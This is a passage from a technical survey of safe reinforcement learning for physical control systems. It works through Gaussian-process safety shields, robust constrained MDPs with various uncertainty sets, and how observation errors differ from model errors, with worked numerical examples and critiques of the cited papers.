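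The second test was a simulated line of five cars in which the controller drove the fourth. The rough model left out drag and described the other drivers' behaviour inaccurately, and the barrier function enforced a gap of at least 2 metres. Almost every trial without corrections had collisions, even late in training, but no gap fell below the minimum when corrections were used. DDPG never learned to drive well in this task but stayed safe with the corrections, because they don't depend on the policy being good.

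Cheng and colleagues prove that the state stays in the safe set with probability $1-\delta$ if the program always has a solution. Requiring a car to stay at least 2 metres behind the next one alone doesn't guarantee a solution, because a car 3 metres behind and closing fast can't brake in time. The designer has to supply a set in which a safe action always exists, which Cheng and colleagues say is difficult to compute.

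### Checking for a way back

The method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) needs only a small set of states within which a simple linear backup controller can keep the system indefinitely. The learned policy may leave this set as long as the backup controller could bring the system back.

Before each action, the shield uses the Gaussian process to predict what would happen if the policy acted once and the backup controller then took over for $N$ steps. Each prediction starts from an uncertain state, so the uncertainty accumulates. The exact distribution has no convenient formula, so the method replaces it at every step with a Gaussian of the same mean and covariance, which gives a sequence of ellipsoids. If all of them lie within the safety limits and the last lies inside the backup set, the shield allows the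 policy's action; otherwise, the backup controller acts.

The size of the ellipsoids depends on the failure probability that the designer will accept at each step. At 0.0001, they extend 3.72 standard deviations from the mean, and the worst value in the $0.8$ example becomes 0.986, which only just passes. These probabilities add up over a run, so 200 steps at 0.0001 are safe with a probability of at least 98%. (The paper sometimes prints 0.00001, but its bounds match 0.0001.) An earlier shield that simulates random futures would need about 46,000 simulations per check for the same tolerance. The analytic check avoids these simulations but is still slow. Goodall reports 0.75 seconds per action for a five-step recovery on a cart-pole and 6.5 seconds for 100 steps. Physical robots often need dozens of actions a second.

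Goodall tested the shield on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs each. The table gives the mean return at the end of training for five of the tasks, with the measured probability of staying safe in brackets. DMPS is another shield, which uses the exact dynamics and ran without noise. CPO and PPO-Lag are model-free methods that train for a CMDP.

| Task | Goodall's shield | DMPS | CPO | PPO-Lag |
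|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole at a target speed | 30.7 (100%) | 65.1 (100%) | 152.0 (98.0%) | 171.0 (81.1%) |
| Mountain car | 91.3 (100%) | 81.2 (100%) | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88.4%) |
| Second obstacle course | 22.9 (100%) | 20.2 (100%) | 15.3 (93.9%) | 34.2 (0%) |
| Road with a speed limit | 23.0 (100%) | 22.8 (100%) | 22.9 (97.4%) | 22.9 (0%) |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 1000 (100%) | 1000 (100%) | 1005 (97.6%) | 624 (0%) |

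The shield kept the system safe in all ten tasks, though sometimes with much lower performance, as in the cart-pole row. The Hopper result is weaker than it looks because the shield overrode the learned policy at every step. The whole score came from the backup controller keeping the robot upright.

The 100% figures also describe only the end of training. Early on, the Gaussian process was badly calibrated and some runs broke their limits. The guarantee assumes good calibration, smooth dynamics and predictions close enough to Gaussian. Goodall tested the last assumption by sampling 5,000 futures per task. On the obstacle courses, the samples failed a standard normality test at every step from 12 to 20. With 5,000 samples, the test detects small deviations, and Goodall suggests that the approximate sampling may have caused some of them. But a tolerance of 0.0001 depends on the far tails, where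 small deviations matter most.

### Training on many sampled models

These three methods protect a limit that must hold at every step. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, protect the cost budget of a CMDP while the model is still uncertain. They want the expected total cost to stay within $\kappa$ for every dynamics function inside the Gaussian-process interval. Finding the worst of these infinitely many functions is intractable, so they draw $M$ random functions from the Gaussian process, clip each to the interval, and look for the policy with the highest reward that meets a slightly lower budget in all of them:

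$$J_c(\pi, f^m) \le \kappa - \Delta_\zeta \qquad \text{for } m = 1, \dots, M.$$

With enough samples, at least one is probably within a small distance $\zeta$ of the true dynamics everywhere. The expected cost under that sample, which need not be identified, differs from the true expected cost by at most $\Delta_\zeta$, so the true expected cost is at most $\kappa$.

In each episode, the policy must also pass through states whose total uncertainty is high enough to keep improving the model. When no safe policy can meet this requirement, learning stops, because the model is already accurate wherever a safe policy would go.

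Vignola and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, every policy the algorithm runs meets the budget. As in any CMDP, single runs can still exceed it. The proof assumes Gaussian noise in the dynamics, a known bound $B$ on the error of the rough model, and at least one policy that is safe, with some margin, for every function within that bound. The number of samples must be at least

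$$M \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log\!\big(1 - e^{-d_x(B^2/2 + \phi(\zeta))}\big)},$$

where $d_x$ is the number of state variables and $\phi(\zeta)$ grows as $\zeta$ shrinks. For two state variables, $\delta = 0.05$, $B = 2$ and $\phi = 3$, this is about 66,000 samples. With $B = 3$ it is nearly 10 million.

The budget reduction is $\Delta_\zeta = \zeta\sqrt{d_x}\,T^2 C_{\max}/\sigma_w$ for a run of $T$ steps with $d_x$ state variables, a cost of at most $C_{\max}$ per step and noise $\sigma_w$. With two state variables, 200 steps, a cost of at most 1 per step and noise of 0.01, keeping the reduction below 1 requires a sample within about $\zeta = 0.0000002$ of the true dynamics everywhere. The theorem shows that the approach is sound, but practitioners can't use it to choose the number of samples. Vignola and colleagues say that far fewer samples are enough in their experiments.

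On two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a cart-pole, the method stayed within budget in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that applied the budget only to the mean prediction exceeded it in both tasks. The two versions differ only in how they treat uncertainty in the safety constraint, so this is good evidence that the margin itself prevents violations.

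The method also ran on a real remote-controlled race car that takes 60 actions a second and has to reach a goal behind a pile of tyres. The model was an ensemble of neural networks, first trained on recorded drives. Over three training runs, the car improved on its initial policy and stayed safe, while a version using only the mean estimate had higher collision costs. The theorem covers only Gaussian processes, so the experiment is the only evidence that the car is safe.

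### The kernel and the smoothness constant

The main objection to this whole approach is that $\beta\sigma$ contains the true error only if the designer has made two good choices beforehand. The kernel determines $\sigma$, and a smoothness constant $B$ goes into $\beta$. In Vignola and colleagues' version,

$$\beta_n = B + \sqrt{2\big(\gamma + 1 + \ln(d_x/\delta)\big)},$$

where $\gamma$ measures how much the data could reveal about the unknown function. $B$ bounds the function's norm in the kernel's *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, which is large for functions that vary more sharply than the kernel suggests. No instrument measures $B$.

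A wrong kernel can make the model overconfident. In the example with one measurement, $\sigma$ was 0.080 one unit away. If the designer sets the length scale to 3 instead of 1, $\sigma$ drops to 0.034 with the same data. If 1 was right, the interval is less than half as wide as it should be. The formula for $\sigma$ doesn't contain the measured values $y$, so surprising measurements don't widen the interval unless someone refits the kernel. Goodall refits it to the data during training. That helps where there are data, but a car that has only driven on dry roads has no data on ice.

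Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that safe learning is impossible in general without some assumption of this kind, because in a system that can jump, a slight change of policy may produce completely different behaviour. This doesn't tell a designer which $B$ to use. Vignola and colleagues suggest building the rough model from a simulator or earlier recordings and letting $B$ cover the difference between that model and the real machine, but someone still has to bound that difference.

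A designer could also choose a large $B$ to be safe, but the controller would then need more data. With $B = 1$, $\gamma = 10$, two state variables and $\delta = 0.05$, $\beta$ is 6.4. The worst value in the $0.8$ example is then 1.12, so the controller rejects the action until more data reduce $\sigma$ to 0.031.

The experiments avoid this problem by using a smaller multiplier. Berkenkamp and colleagues call the theoretical intervals conservative and use 2, and Cheng and colleagues give 2 as the value for 95% confidence. But that confidence applies to one state. If the errors at 200 steps were independent, all 200 intervals would hold with a probability of about 0.004%. The real odds are much better because errors at neighbouring states are strongly correlated and most steps are far from a limit. But nobody has proved how much better, and the clean results with $\beta = 2$ come from smooth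 simulated systems with few state variables.

Goodall mentions a different assumption, that the true dynamics are a random draw from the Gaussian process. The bound then depends on $L_f$, the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, instead of $B$. $L_f$ is easier to interpret, and engineers can estimate it from data. That data still comes from states the system has visited, so the estimate would not account for the ice either.

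## How does planning for the worst model in a set work?

A controller built on a Gaussian process gets its safety margin from the model it has learned. A robust constrained MDP (robust CMDP) doesn't need a learned model. The designer specifies an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ of transition kernels, and training looks for the policy with the highest worst-case reward among those that stay within the cost budget under every kernel in the set:

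$$\max_\pi \; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J_r(\pi, P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J_c(\pi, P) \le \kappa.$$

Here $J_r(\pi,P)$ and $J_c(\pi,P)$ are the usual expected totals when policy $\pi$ runs under kernel $P$.

If the set is (s,a)-rectangular, a policy's worst-case future cost from each state solves

$$V_c(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[\, c(s,a) + \gamma \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{sa}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V_c(s') \Big].$$

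The worst-case reward solves the same equation with $r$ in place of $c$ and a minimum in place of the maximum. Applying the right-hand side once is called a *backup*, and repeated backups converge to the solution.

These equations only evaluate a given policy. With a budget, a planner can't find the best policy by choosing the best action in each state separately, because whether the policy can take a high-cost action in one state and stay within budget depends on the costs it incurs in the others.

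### One backup under five uncertainty sets

Suppose a car takes an action that has an immediate cost of 0. Under the estimated kernel, the tyres grip with probability 0.95, leading to a future cost of 0, and slip with probability 0.05, leading to a future cost of 10. Ignoring discounting, the expected cost is 0.5, which is within a budget of 1.

A *contamination* set mixes the estimated distribution $\hat{p}$ with any other distribution $q$:

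$$\mathcal{P}_{sa} = \{(1-R)\,\hat{p} + R\,q\}.$$

With $R = 0.1$, the worst $q$ always leads to a slip, and the expected cost becomes $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 10 = 1.45$. The action meets the budget under the nominal kernel but exceeds it under the worst kernel.

This set is popular partly because the backup is so easy to compute. Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, use it in a learner that needs no model at all. After each recorded transition to a state $s'$, the learner moves its cost estimate towards

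$$c + \gamma\big[(1-R)\,V(s') + R \max_{x} V(x)\big].$$

The learner uses the observed next state in place of $\hat{p}$ and takes the maximum from its table of values. With finitely many states and actions, the estimates provably converge to the correct worst-case values, and learning them requires only a constant factor more data than ordinary learning.

Other sets give different answers for the same action:

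| Uncertainty set | What the adversary may change | Worst expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination, $R = 0.1$ | replace the outcome with any state, 10% of the time | 1.45 |
| Total variation, radius 0.1 | move 0.1 of the probability to any state | 1.5 |
| Relative entropy, 95% confidence after 100 occasions | reweight outcomes that $\hat{p}$ allows | 0.98 |
| Wasserstein, radius 0.1 m | move probability between states, paying for distance | 2.5 if the two states are 0.5 m apart, 0.75 if they are 4 m apart |
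| Simulator range, slip probability 0.03 to 0.08 | choose the friction | 0.8 |

The costs depend on the radii, so the table doesn't rank the sets in general. But every contamination set lies inside the total variation set with the same radius, which makes total variation the more conservative of the two. Its cost in the table is 1.5, against 1.45 for contamination. Wang and Zou infer the opposite, that total variation is less conservative.

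Both of these sets let the adversary send the car to any state. If a state at the bottom of a ravine had a future cost of 40, the worst cases would rise to 4.45 and 4.5, even if the nearest ravine were a mile away. The relative-entropy set (Iyengar's construction from recorded data) prevents this because any outcome with zero probability under $\hat{p}$ also has zero probability under every model in the set. But this also excludes dangerous outcomes that are missing from the data.

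The Wasserstein distance weights each movement of probability by how far it goes, so a shift to a nearby state adds less to the distance than an equal shift to a faraway one. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues, 2023) uses a generalisation in which the designer chooses the weights. Total variation is the special case where every move has the same weight.

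A range of simulator parameters is the most realistic kind of set, because each kernel in it describes a machine that could exist. But it requires a simulator with adjustable physics, and it covers only the constants the designer thought to vary.

### Why a budget makes the problem harder

The worst kernel for reward can differ from the worst kernel for cost. Suppose a car earns reward for distance and incurs a cost for speeding, with a cost budget of 5. In a tailwind, a policy earns a reward of 100 and incurs a cost of 6, which exceeds the budget. A headwind is worse for reward, which falls to 80, but better for cost, which falls to 2.

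The training algorithm has to evaluate reward and cost against separate adversaries, because a single adversary that minimises the penalised reward $r - \lambda c$ can miss the kernel where the policy breaks its budget. With $\lambda = 2$, the total is 76 in the headwind and 88 in the tailwind, so the adversary picks the headwind. The algorithm then measures a cost of 2, which is under budget, and lowers $\lambda$, even though the policy still breaks its budget in a tailwind. Ordinary Lagrangian methods rely on the reward and cost values adding up to the value of a single combined reward. Wang, Miao and Zou (2022), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this no longer holds for the two robust values when the adversaries are separate.

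Even with separate adversaries, there may be no price that leads to the best policy. Take three policies and the same budget of 5:

| Policy | Worst-case reward | Worst-case cost | Score at price $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 9 | $100 - 4\lambda$ |
| B | 60 | 1 | $60 + 4\lambda$ |
| C | 70 | 5 | $70$ |

The score is the reward minus $\lambda$ times the overspend. A scores highest when $\lambda$ is below 5, and B scores highest when $\lambda$ is above 5. At $\lambda = 5$ they tie at 80. C does not score highest at any value of $\lambda$, although it is the best policy that stays within budget. The difference between 80 and C's reward of 70 is the *duality gap*.

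An ordinary CMDP has no duality gap if some policy keeps its cost strictly below the budget. If the car tosses a coin at the start of each run to choose between A and B, it averages a reward of 80 and a cost of 5, and some stationary policy has exactly the same averages. In a robust CMDP, the stationary policy that matches the coin toss depends on the kernel, so a policy that matches it in a headwind may not match it in a tailwind.

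Wang and colleagues prove part of this. The usual proof that the gap is zero needs the set of *visitation distributions* to be convex, meaning that any average of two members is also in the set. A visitation distribution is the discounted share of time a policy spends on each state-action pair. Wang and colleagues construct a robust MDP in which this set is not convex when each policy runs under its own worst kernel, so the usual proof doesn't apply. They don't give an example of a robust CMDP with a gap, and say only that strong duality "may not hold".

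The *epigraph form* avoids Lagrange multipliers. It fixes a target reward and looks for the policy with the smallest violation, which is the larger of the shortfall in reward and the excess of cost over its limit. With a target of 70, the violations are 4 for A, 10 for B and 0 for C, so the search finds C. With any higher target, every policy has a positive violation, so 70 is the best achievable reward. Finding the policy with the smallest violation is still difficult, because each policy has its own worst kernels.

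### Two algorithms for the robust budget

Wang and colleagues keep the Lagrange multiplier and accept that there may be a duality gap. They mainly criticize two 2020 methods for estimating worst-case values correctly but then improving the policy with an ordinary gradient. That gradient treats the worst kernel as fixed, but the worst kernel may change with the policy, so the update may not improve the policy. Their robust primal-dual method instead uses the true gradient of the worst-case values. For contamination sets, this gradient doesn't exist everywhere because the worst state can switch abruptly, so they replace the minimum with a smooth approximation.

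The method provably gets within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of a stationary point in a number of steps proportional to $\epsilon^{-4}$. If the Lagrange multiplier on the constraint ends up below a preset cap, the resulting policy violates the constraint by at most $2\epsilon$. At a stationary point, small changes to the policy no longer help, but there could be a much better policy elsewhere.

The tests used randomly generated problems, a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid, and Frozen-Lake, an 8 × 8 grid of ice with holes, with 20% and 30% contamination. An ordinary primal-dual learner broke the constraint in the worst case. The new method and the older heuristic both met it, and the new method earned more reward. But the quantities in the constraints were largely random numbers, and the tests measured the worst case over the same set used in training. They confirm that the algorithm solves the stated problem,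 but they don't show how it performs on kernels outside the set.

Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, do not use a penalty weight. They argue that a method that adjusts this weight will violate the constraint during training until the weight is large enough. Their algorithm, robust constrained policy optimisation (RCPO), makes each update in two steps. It first finds the worst kernel for reward by gradient descent over kernels, and improves the policy under that kernel while staying within a small distance $\delta$ of the current policy. It then finds the worst kernel for the constraint and moves to the nearest policy that satisfies the constraint under that kernel. An older method, CPO, improves reward and enforces the constraint in a single step. It can get stuck when the current policy already violates the constraint, because there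 may be no policy nearby that satisfies it.

The second step relies on an approximation around the current policy, so some violation remains possible. Sun and colleagues bound it, but the bound is too loose to use. It is at least

$$\frac{3\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|}}{(1-\gamma)^3}\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{2}},$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. With four actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.001$, this comes to 134, while the constrained total can never exceed 10. Their bound on reward has the same form. It limits how far the worst-case reward can fall in one update, and doesn't guarantee that it rises.

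The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. Here the constraint is a benefit that must stay above a threshold, which is the same problem with the sign reversed. Sun and colleagues compared RCPO with PCPO, which enforces the constraint but doesn't account for model error, and with robust value iteration, which accounts for model error but has no constraint. Only RCPO met the constraint on a gambling problem with a threshold of 2.5 and on Frozen-Lake with a threshold of 0.7. This is good evidence that a controller needs to both enforce the constraint and account for model error, since each baseline does only one. On a third problem, a chain of states with a threshold of 6, all three methods met the constraint. RCPO also met it on Point Gather, a simulated continuous-control task with random noise in the environment, and earned much more reward than CPO and PCPO.

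### Perturbing recorded transitions

Searching over kernels is slow when the state is a list of continuous numbers. Queeney and colleagues prove that for optimal-transport sets, the learner can displace the recorded next states instead. For the cost, it looks for a function $g$ that solves

$$\max_g \; \mathbb{E}\big[V_c(g(\hat{s}'))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[d(\hat{s}', g(\hat{s}'))\big] \le \text{radius},$$

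where $\hat{s}'$ is the recorded next state and $d$ is the charge for moving it. In practice $g$ is a neural network that changes each recorded step by a percentage, 2% on average. If the record shows a car moving from 10.0 to 10.5 metres, a 2% change puts it at 10.51 or 10.49. A second network does the same for reward.

The displaced states appear only in the value backups. The car never visits them during training, so nobody has to interfere with it or alter a simulator. The displaced states represent places where the car could actually end up, and the policy would observe them correctly.

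*Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) presents a less cautious approach called RAMU. It puts a probability distribution over kernels and uses a weighted average that gives worse kernels more weight. For each recorded transition, the learner draws five random displacements of up to 20%, estimates the future cost after each, and sorts the estimates. With the paper's chosen risk measure, the weights from worst to best are about 46%, 23%, 15%, 10% and 6%. If the five estimates were 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1, a plain average would give 4, the worst case 10 and RAMU about 6.3. Queeney and Benosman prove that this method is equivalent to planning for the worst *distribution* over kernels within a certain set.

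Both methods were tested on the same five simulated tasks, in which a cart-pole swings up or a robot walks or runs on two or four legs. Each run lasts 1,000 steps, and the budget allows 100 steps that violate the constraint. Policies trained for a million steps in one environment and were then tested in a range of altered ones. Reward and cost in the table are relative to standard safe reinforcement learning.

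| Training method | Tests within budget | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe reinforcement learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Optimal-transport perturbations | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| RAMU | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| RAMU with a plain average | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Harmful actions 10% of the time | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Harmful actions 5% of the time | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| Varied simulator, right parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
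| Varied simulator, wrong parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |

Standard training, which ignores model error, broke the budget in about half the tests. Most of RAMU's improvement comes from training on varied transitions. Taking a plain average over them raises the share of safe tests from 51% to 74%, and weighting bad outcomes more heavily adds another six points.

Varying the simulator produced the highest reward when training varied the same physical parameter as the tests, but the benefit almost disappeared when training varied a different one. This is the main weakness of parameter ranges, and the transport method largely avoids it because it doesn't require assuming which parameter is wrong. Training with harmful actions gave about the same safety as training with transport perturbations, but it required an adversary to intervene during training. Queeney and colleagues found that these interventions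 led to the highest training cost of any method, while their transport method had the lowest.

A formal guarantee covers every kernel in the set, yet the transport method stayed within budget in only 87% of tests. The failures don't contradict the guarantee, because some altered environments may lie outside a 2% set and neural networks solve the worst-case problem only approximately. Nobody checked which of these caused the failures.

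### Fuz-RL

*Fuz-RL* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest of these methods. It addresses the fact that errors can compound, so that a wrong mass and a wrong length together may do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. Ordinary probabilities can't express this because they add up, so the method uses a *fuzzy measure*, which can give a combination of error levels more weight than the sum of its parts. The method perturbs each state with random noise at ten increasing levels, estimates the future reward and cost at each level, and combines the estimates with a Choquet integral, the counterpart of an average for fuzzy measures. A neural network learns the weights.

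Wan and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a robust CMDP if the fuzzy measure covers the worst kernels for both reward and cost, but the training doesn't ensure that it does. As the paper describes the implementation, the network's ten weights come from a softmax, so they add up to 1. The paper's equation for the interaction between levels then has only one solution, no interaction, and the Choquet integral becomes an ordinary weighted average. If the code matches this description, any benefit comes from averaging over perturbed states, not from the fuzzy measure.

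The tests added Fuz-RL to three existing safe learners, PPO-Lag, CUP and CPPO, and varied physical constants such as the pole's length and the quadrotor's mass. The table shows the average rate of constraint violations without and with Fuz-RL, and RAMU's rate on the same tasks.

| Task | PPO-Lag | CUP | CPPO | RAMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, balancing | 0.27 → 0.22 | 0.30 → 0.25 | 0.31 → 0.28 | 0.20 |
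| Cart-pole, tracking a path | 0.21 → 0.22 | 0.18 → 0.14 | 0.32 → 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Quadrotor, stabilising | 0.28 → 0.13 | 0.14 → 0.14 | 0.17 → 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Quadrotor, tracking a path | 0.58 → 0.38 | 0.12 → 0.12 | 0.73 → 0.59 | 0.31 |

Fuz-RL had a lower violation rate than its base learner in nine of twelve comparisons, though several of the differences are smaller than the spread between runs. Compared with RAMU, its violation rate was lower in four cases, higher in seven and the same in one. It earned more reward than RAMU in ten of the twelve, so the two methods mostly differ in how they balance reward and safety. Several violation rates remain high under every method, such as 0.38 and 0.59 on the last task.

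### Is planning for the worst case too cautious?

Wan and colleagues repeat a common objection to worst-case planning, that it produces overly conservative policies. In the slipping car example, if the true slip probability is 0.05, the action is fine, but a planner that assumes 10% contamination rejects it unnecessarily. A small change in the assumed contamination can also change the decision. At 5% the worst expected cost is 0.975, which is within the budget of 1, and at 6% it is 1.07. The pessimism also builds up over a run. In 200 steps, 10% contamination lets the adversary move the car to the worst of all possible states about 20 times, which would not happen on a real road.

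If the set is too large, there may be no policy that stays within budget under every kernel, which leaves the planner without a solution. Reward-only planning doesn't have this problem because it has no budget to meet. In their proofs, Wang and colleagues assume that at least one policy meets the constraint with some margin in the worst case. Whether this is true depends on the set's radius.

These objections apply to particular sets, and designers can choose better ones in several ways. They can let data determine the radius. With the relative-entropy set, the car's worst expected cost falls from 0.98 after 100 recorded occasions to 0.64 after 1,000, if the estimated slip probability stays at 0.05. They can also limit the adversary to plausible changes, as the transport method does. At a radius of 2%, that method's caution was worthwhile, because it earned 6% more than standard training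 on average across the altered environments, though it usually earned less in the unaltered one. Only the learner that faced harmful actions 10% of the time earned less than standard training overall.

Softening the worst case seems to gain little. RAMU earned slightly more reward than the transport method (1.08 against 1.06), but the difference was not statistically significant. RAMU was also significantly less safe and had a significantly higher cost.

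Designers can also wait to add caution until the controller runs. In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026) first train a policy and a model in the ordinary way. Before each action, the controller then simulates several futures with the learned model, shifts every predicted state to the most harmful point within a chosen radius, and picks the action that does best under those shifts. It stops a simulation early where several copies of the model disagree. Without this cutoff, the controller did worse than the original policy in a test on a simulated robot arm.

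Changing the radius requires no retraining, so an engineer can try several values. On a one-legged hopping robot with an altered torso mass, radii of 0.045, 0.06 and 0.075 all worked well, but performance fell at 0.12. The method has no formal guarantee because its adversary attacks the ordinary value estimate instead of the worst-case one. It also handles only reward, so it does not ensure that the robot stays within a cost budget.

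## Does protection against model error cover observation error?

The guarantees in the last two sections all assume that the controller observes its own state correctly. In methods that learn a model, the controller relies on this assumption when it uses its confidence bound. Berkenkamp and colleagues' bound holds at every state, but the controller has to evaluate it at the current state, which it knows only through an observation. In a robust CMDP, the assumption is part of the definition. In Wan and colleagues' formulation, the adversary may pick any kernel in the uncertainty set, but the action always comes from $\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$, where $s_t$ is the true state.

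### What a wrong reading does to a certificate

In the earlier Gaussian-process example, the limit was 1.0 and the model predicted a next state of 0.8, give or take 0.1. The worst value was 0.9, so the controller certified the action. Now let the reading be off by 0.1, and let the next state change by at most 3 per unit of change in the present state. The controller has made its prediction for a state 0.1 away from the one it is in, so the same action could lead to a next state $3 \times 0.1 = 0.3$ further on. The worst value is now

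$$0.8 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 1.2.$$

The action can break the limit even though the model's interval is correct. More training data removes only the 0.1 that comes from model error, and with a perfect model the worst value is 1.1, still above the limit. For the action to be safe, the reading error must be below about 0.033 with the present model, or about 0.067 with a perfect one.

Observation error affects a Lyapunov check twice, because the check compares the next state with the current one and the error makes both uncertain. In the earlier bowl-shaped example, the check at $x = 0.95$ passed by a margin of 0.0625. The function $v$ changes by at most 2 per unit of state, and the next state changes by at most 1.2 per unit of current state, so a reading error of $\epsilon$ reduces the margin by at most $2 \times (1.2 + 1)\,\epsilon = 4.4\epsilon$. The check therefore tolerates errors up to about 0.014.

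A designer who knows $\epsilon$ can repair the proof by subtracting this amount in advance. But close to the goal, $v$ is almost zero and can't fall by $4.4\epsilon$, so the repaired certificate can only show that the system gets near the goal and stays there.

Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Stability Certificates can be Sample-Efficient*, accept the same weaker conclusion for a different kind of error. They learn certificates from recorded trajectories of a system whose dynamics an adversary can disturb, and assume that the state is fully observed. One of their adversaries adds a disturbance of limited size at every moment. Another adds a disturbance proportional to the state, which they use to represent model error. Under suitable stability assumptions, learning certificates that withstand these disturbances requires only a constant factor more trajectories than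 learning ordinary ones.

Zhang, Tu and colleagues also distinguish between disturbing a system while it generates data and altering the data afterwards, which is what attacks on image classifiers do. A false reading in a control loop is partly both, because it alters a number after the sensor has measured the state, and the policy's response to that number then disturbs the system.

### Is a false reading just another model error?

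If a false reading ends up as a push, a designer might hope to count it as model error and use the existing robust methods. This works for a *fixed* policy. Let $A$ be any set of next states, and let the adversary replace the true state $s$ with the reading $\nu(s)$. The probability of landing in $A$ changes by

$$\sum_a \big[\pi(a \mid \nu(s)) - \pi(a \mid s)\big]\, P(A \mid s, a).$$

Since $P(A \mid s,a)$ is between 0 and 1, this change can't exceed the total variation distance between the two action distributions, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any set of actions. If the policy sensitivity $L$ is measured in total variation, that distance is at most $L$ times the size of the reading error. A perturbation of radius $\epsilon$ therefore moves the next-state distribution by at most $L\epsilon$.

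With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $L = 4$, the limit is 0.2. With $L = 20$, the limit is 1, which has no effect because total variation never exceeds 1.

Planning for even a limit of 0.2 greatly raises the worst expected cost. In the slipping-car example, a total variation radius of 0.1 raised it from 0.5 to 1.5, and a radius of 0.2 raises it to 2.5, against a budget of 1. The planner would reject the action because its uncertainty set lets the adversary send the car to any state, whereas a false reading can only make the car act as it would from a state within 0.05 of its true state.

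The limit also applies to an average over the policy's actions, while the usual uncertainty sets have a radius for each action. Suppose the policy steers left with probability 0.2 at the true state and never at the reported one, so the action distributions differ by 0.2. To produce the same result when the state is reported correctly, the kernel would have to make every left turn behave like a right turn. If the two turns lead to different places, the kernel changes by 1 for the left action, so a set with a radius of 0.2 for each action would not contain the changed kernel.

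$L$ depends partly on how random the policy is. Suppose the average steering command changes by 1 per unit of observation, and the policy adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then $L$ is about 4. If the noise drops to 0.02, $L$ rises to about 20, although the average command responds to the observation as before. Designers often switch this noise off after training, and then any change in the command gives a total variation of 1.

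Measuring how far the next state moves avoids this problem. In the pole example, a reading error of 0.05 moves the next lean by 0.055, with or without noise in the policy. An optimal-transport set could include this shift only if it permits shifts of a fixed size. Queeney and colleagues' version changes each recorded step by a percentage. When the pole is standing still, its step is zero and stays zero under any percentage change, so their set contains no shift there, even though a false reading would start the pole moving.

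Under either measure, the main obstacle is still that the equivalent model error depends on the policy, while a designer fixes the uncertainty set before training. A designer who chooses a radius of 0.2 expecting $L$ to be 4 loses the protection if training produces a policy with $L = 20$, and nothing in a robust CMDP limits $L$. At the other extreme, a policy that always takes the same action has $L = 0$, so false readings don't affect it and any allowance for them is wasted.

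In the three-state SA-MDP example, no policy does at least as well as every other policy from every starting state. A robust MDP with finitely many states and actions and a fixed, compact, (s,a)-rectangular uncertainty set always has such a policy. So no uncertainty set of this kind can give every policy the same worst-case values as the observation adversary does.

Adding the reading to the state alongside the true position does not make observation error a special case of model error. The error is then formally part of the transition kernel, which produces a false reading together with each new position. But the policy in a robust MDP sees the whole state, so it would see the true position and could ignore the reading. Hiding the true position from the policy restores the original problem, which is not a robust MDP.

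### Two meanings of "state perturbation"

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization*, Zhang, Wang and Boedecker (2022) claim that state perturbation is a special case of transition perturbation, so their framework covers it. They mention the SA-MDP work as an example of research on state perturbation. Their own method guards against errors in the parameters of the transition kernel by subtracting a penalty from the value estimate, and the penalty is larger where those parameters matter more.

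Their appendix gives the argument. It writes the perturbed next state as

$$s_p = f(s,a) + \eta + \beta, \qquad \|\beta\| \le 1,$$

where $f$ is the dynamics model, $\eta$ is random noise and $\beta$ is the perturbation. Since $\beta$ can be treated as one more parameter of the model, a method that handles uncertain parameters can handle $\beta$. This is correct, but $\beta$ moves the output of the dynamics model. The system really is at $s_p$, the policy reads $s_p$ correctly, and the next step starts from $s_p$. In an SA-MDP, the policy reads the perturbed state while the next step starts from the true one.

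The difference can decide whether a controller is safe. Suppose a pole's lean triples at each step without a push, and a controller cancels this exactly by pushing with $-3$ times its reading. The limit is again 0.05. If a disturbance displaces the pole by 0.04 at every step, the controller cancels each displacement by the next step, and the lean stays at 0.04. If the pole is upright but the reading is 0.04 too high, the controller pushes by $-0.12$, which moves the lean past the limit on the first step.

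For this controller, a guarantee against false readings of 0.04 would require a guarantee against real displacements of 0.12, which is the reading error multiplied by the controller's gain. So the appendix's argument can cover observation error if the radius of $\beta$ is large enough, but the radius needed again depends on the policy.

### What does carry over

There is still reason to expect some protection, because a policy that meets its budget under every kernel in a set usually has room to spare under the nominal one. For example, a policy with a budget of 5 might have an expected cost of 5 under the worst kernel and 3 under the nominal kernel. If the nominal kernel is correct, false readings can raise the expected cost by up to 2 before the policy exceeds its budget.

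A standard result on the difference between two policies gives a guaranteed minimum for how much error the slack absorbs. Let $\Delta$ be the most that a single different action can add to the expected future cost. If the perturbed readings never differ from the true state by more than $\epsilon$, the expected cost rises by at most

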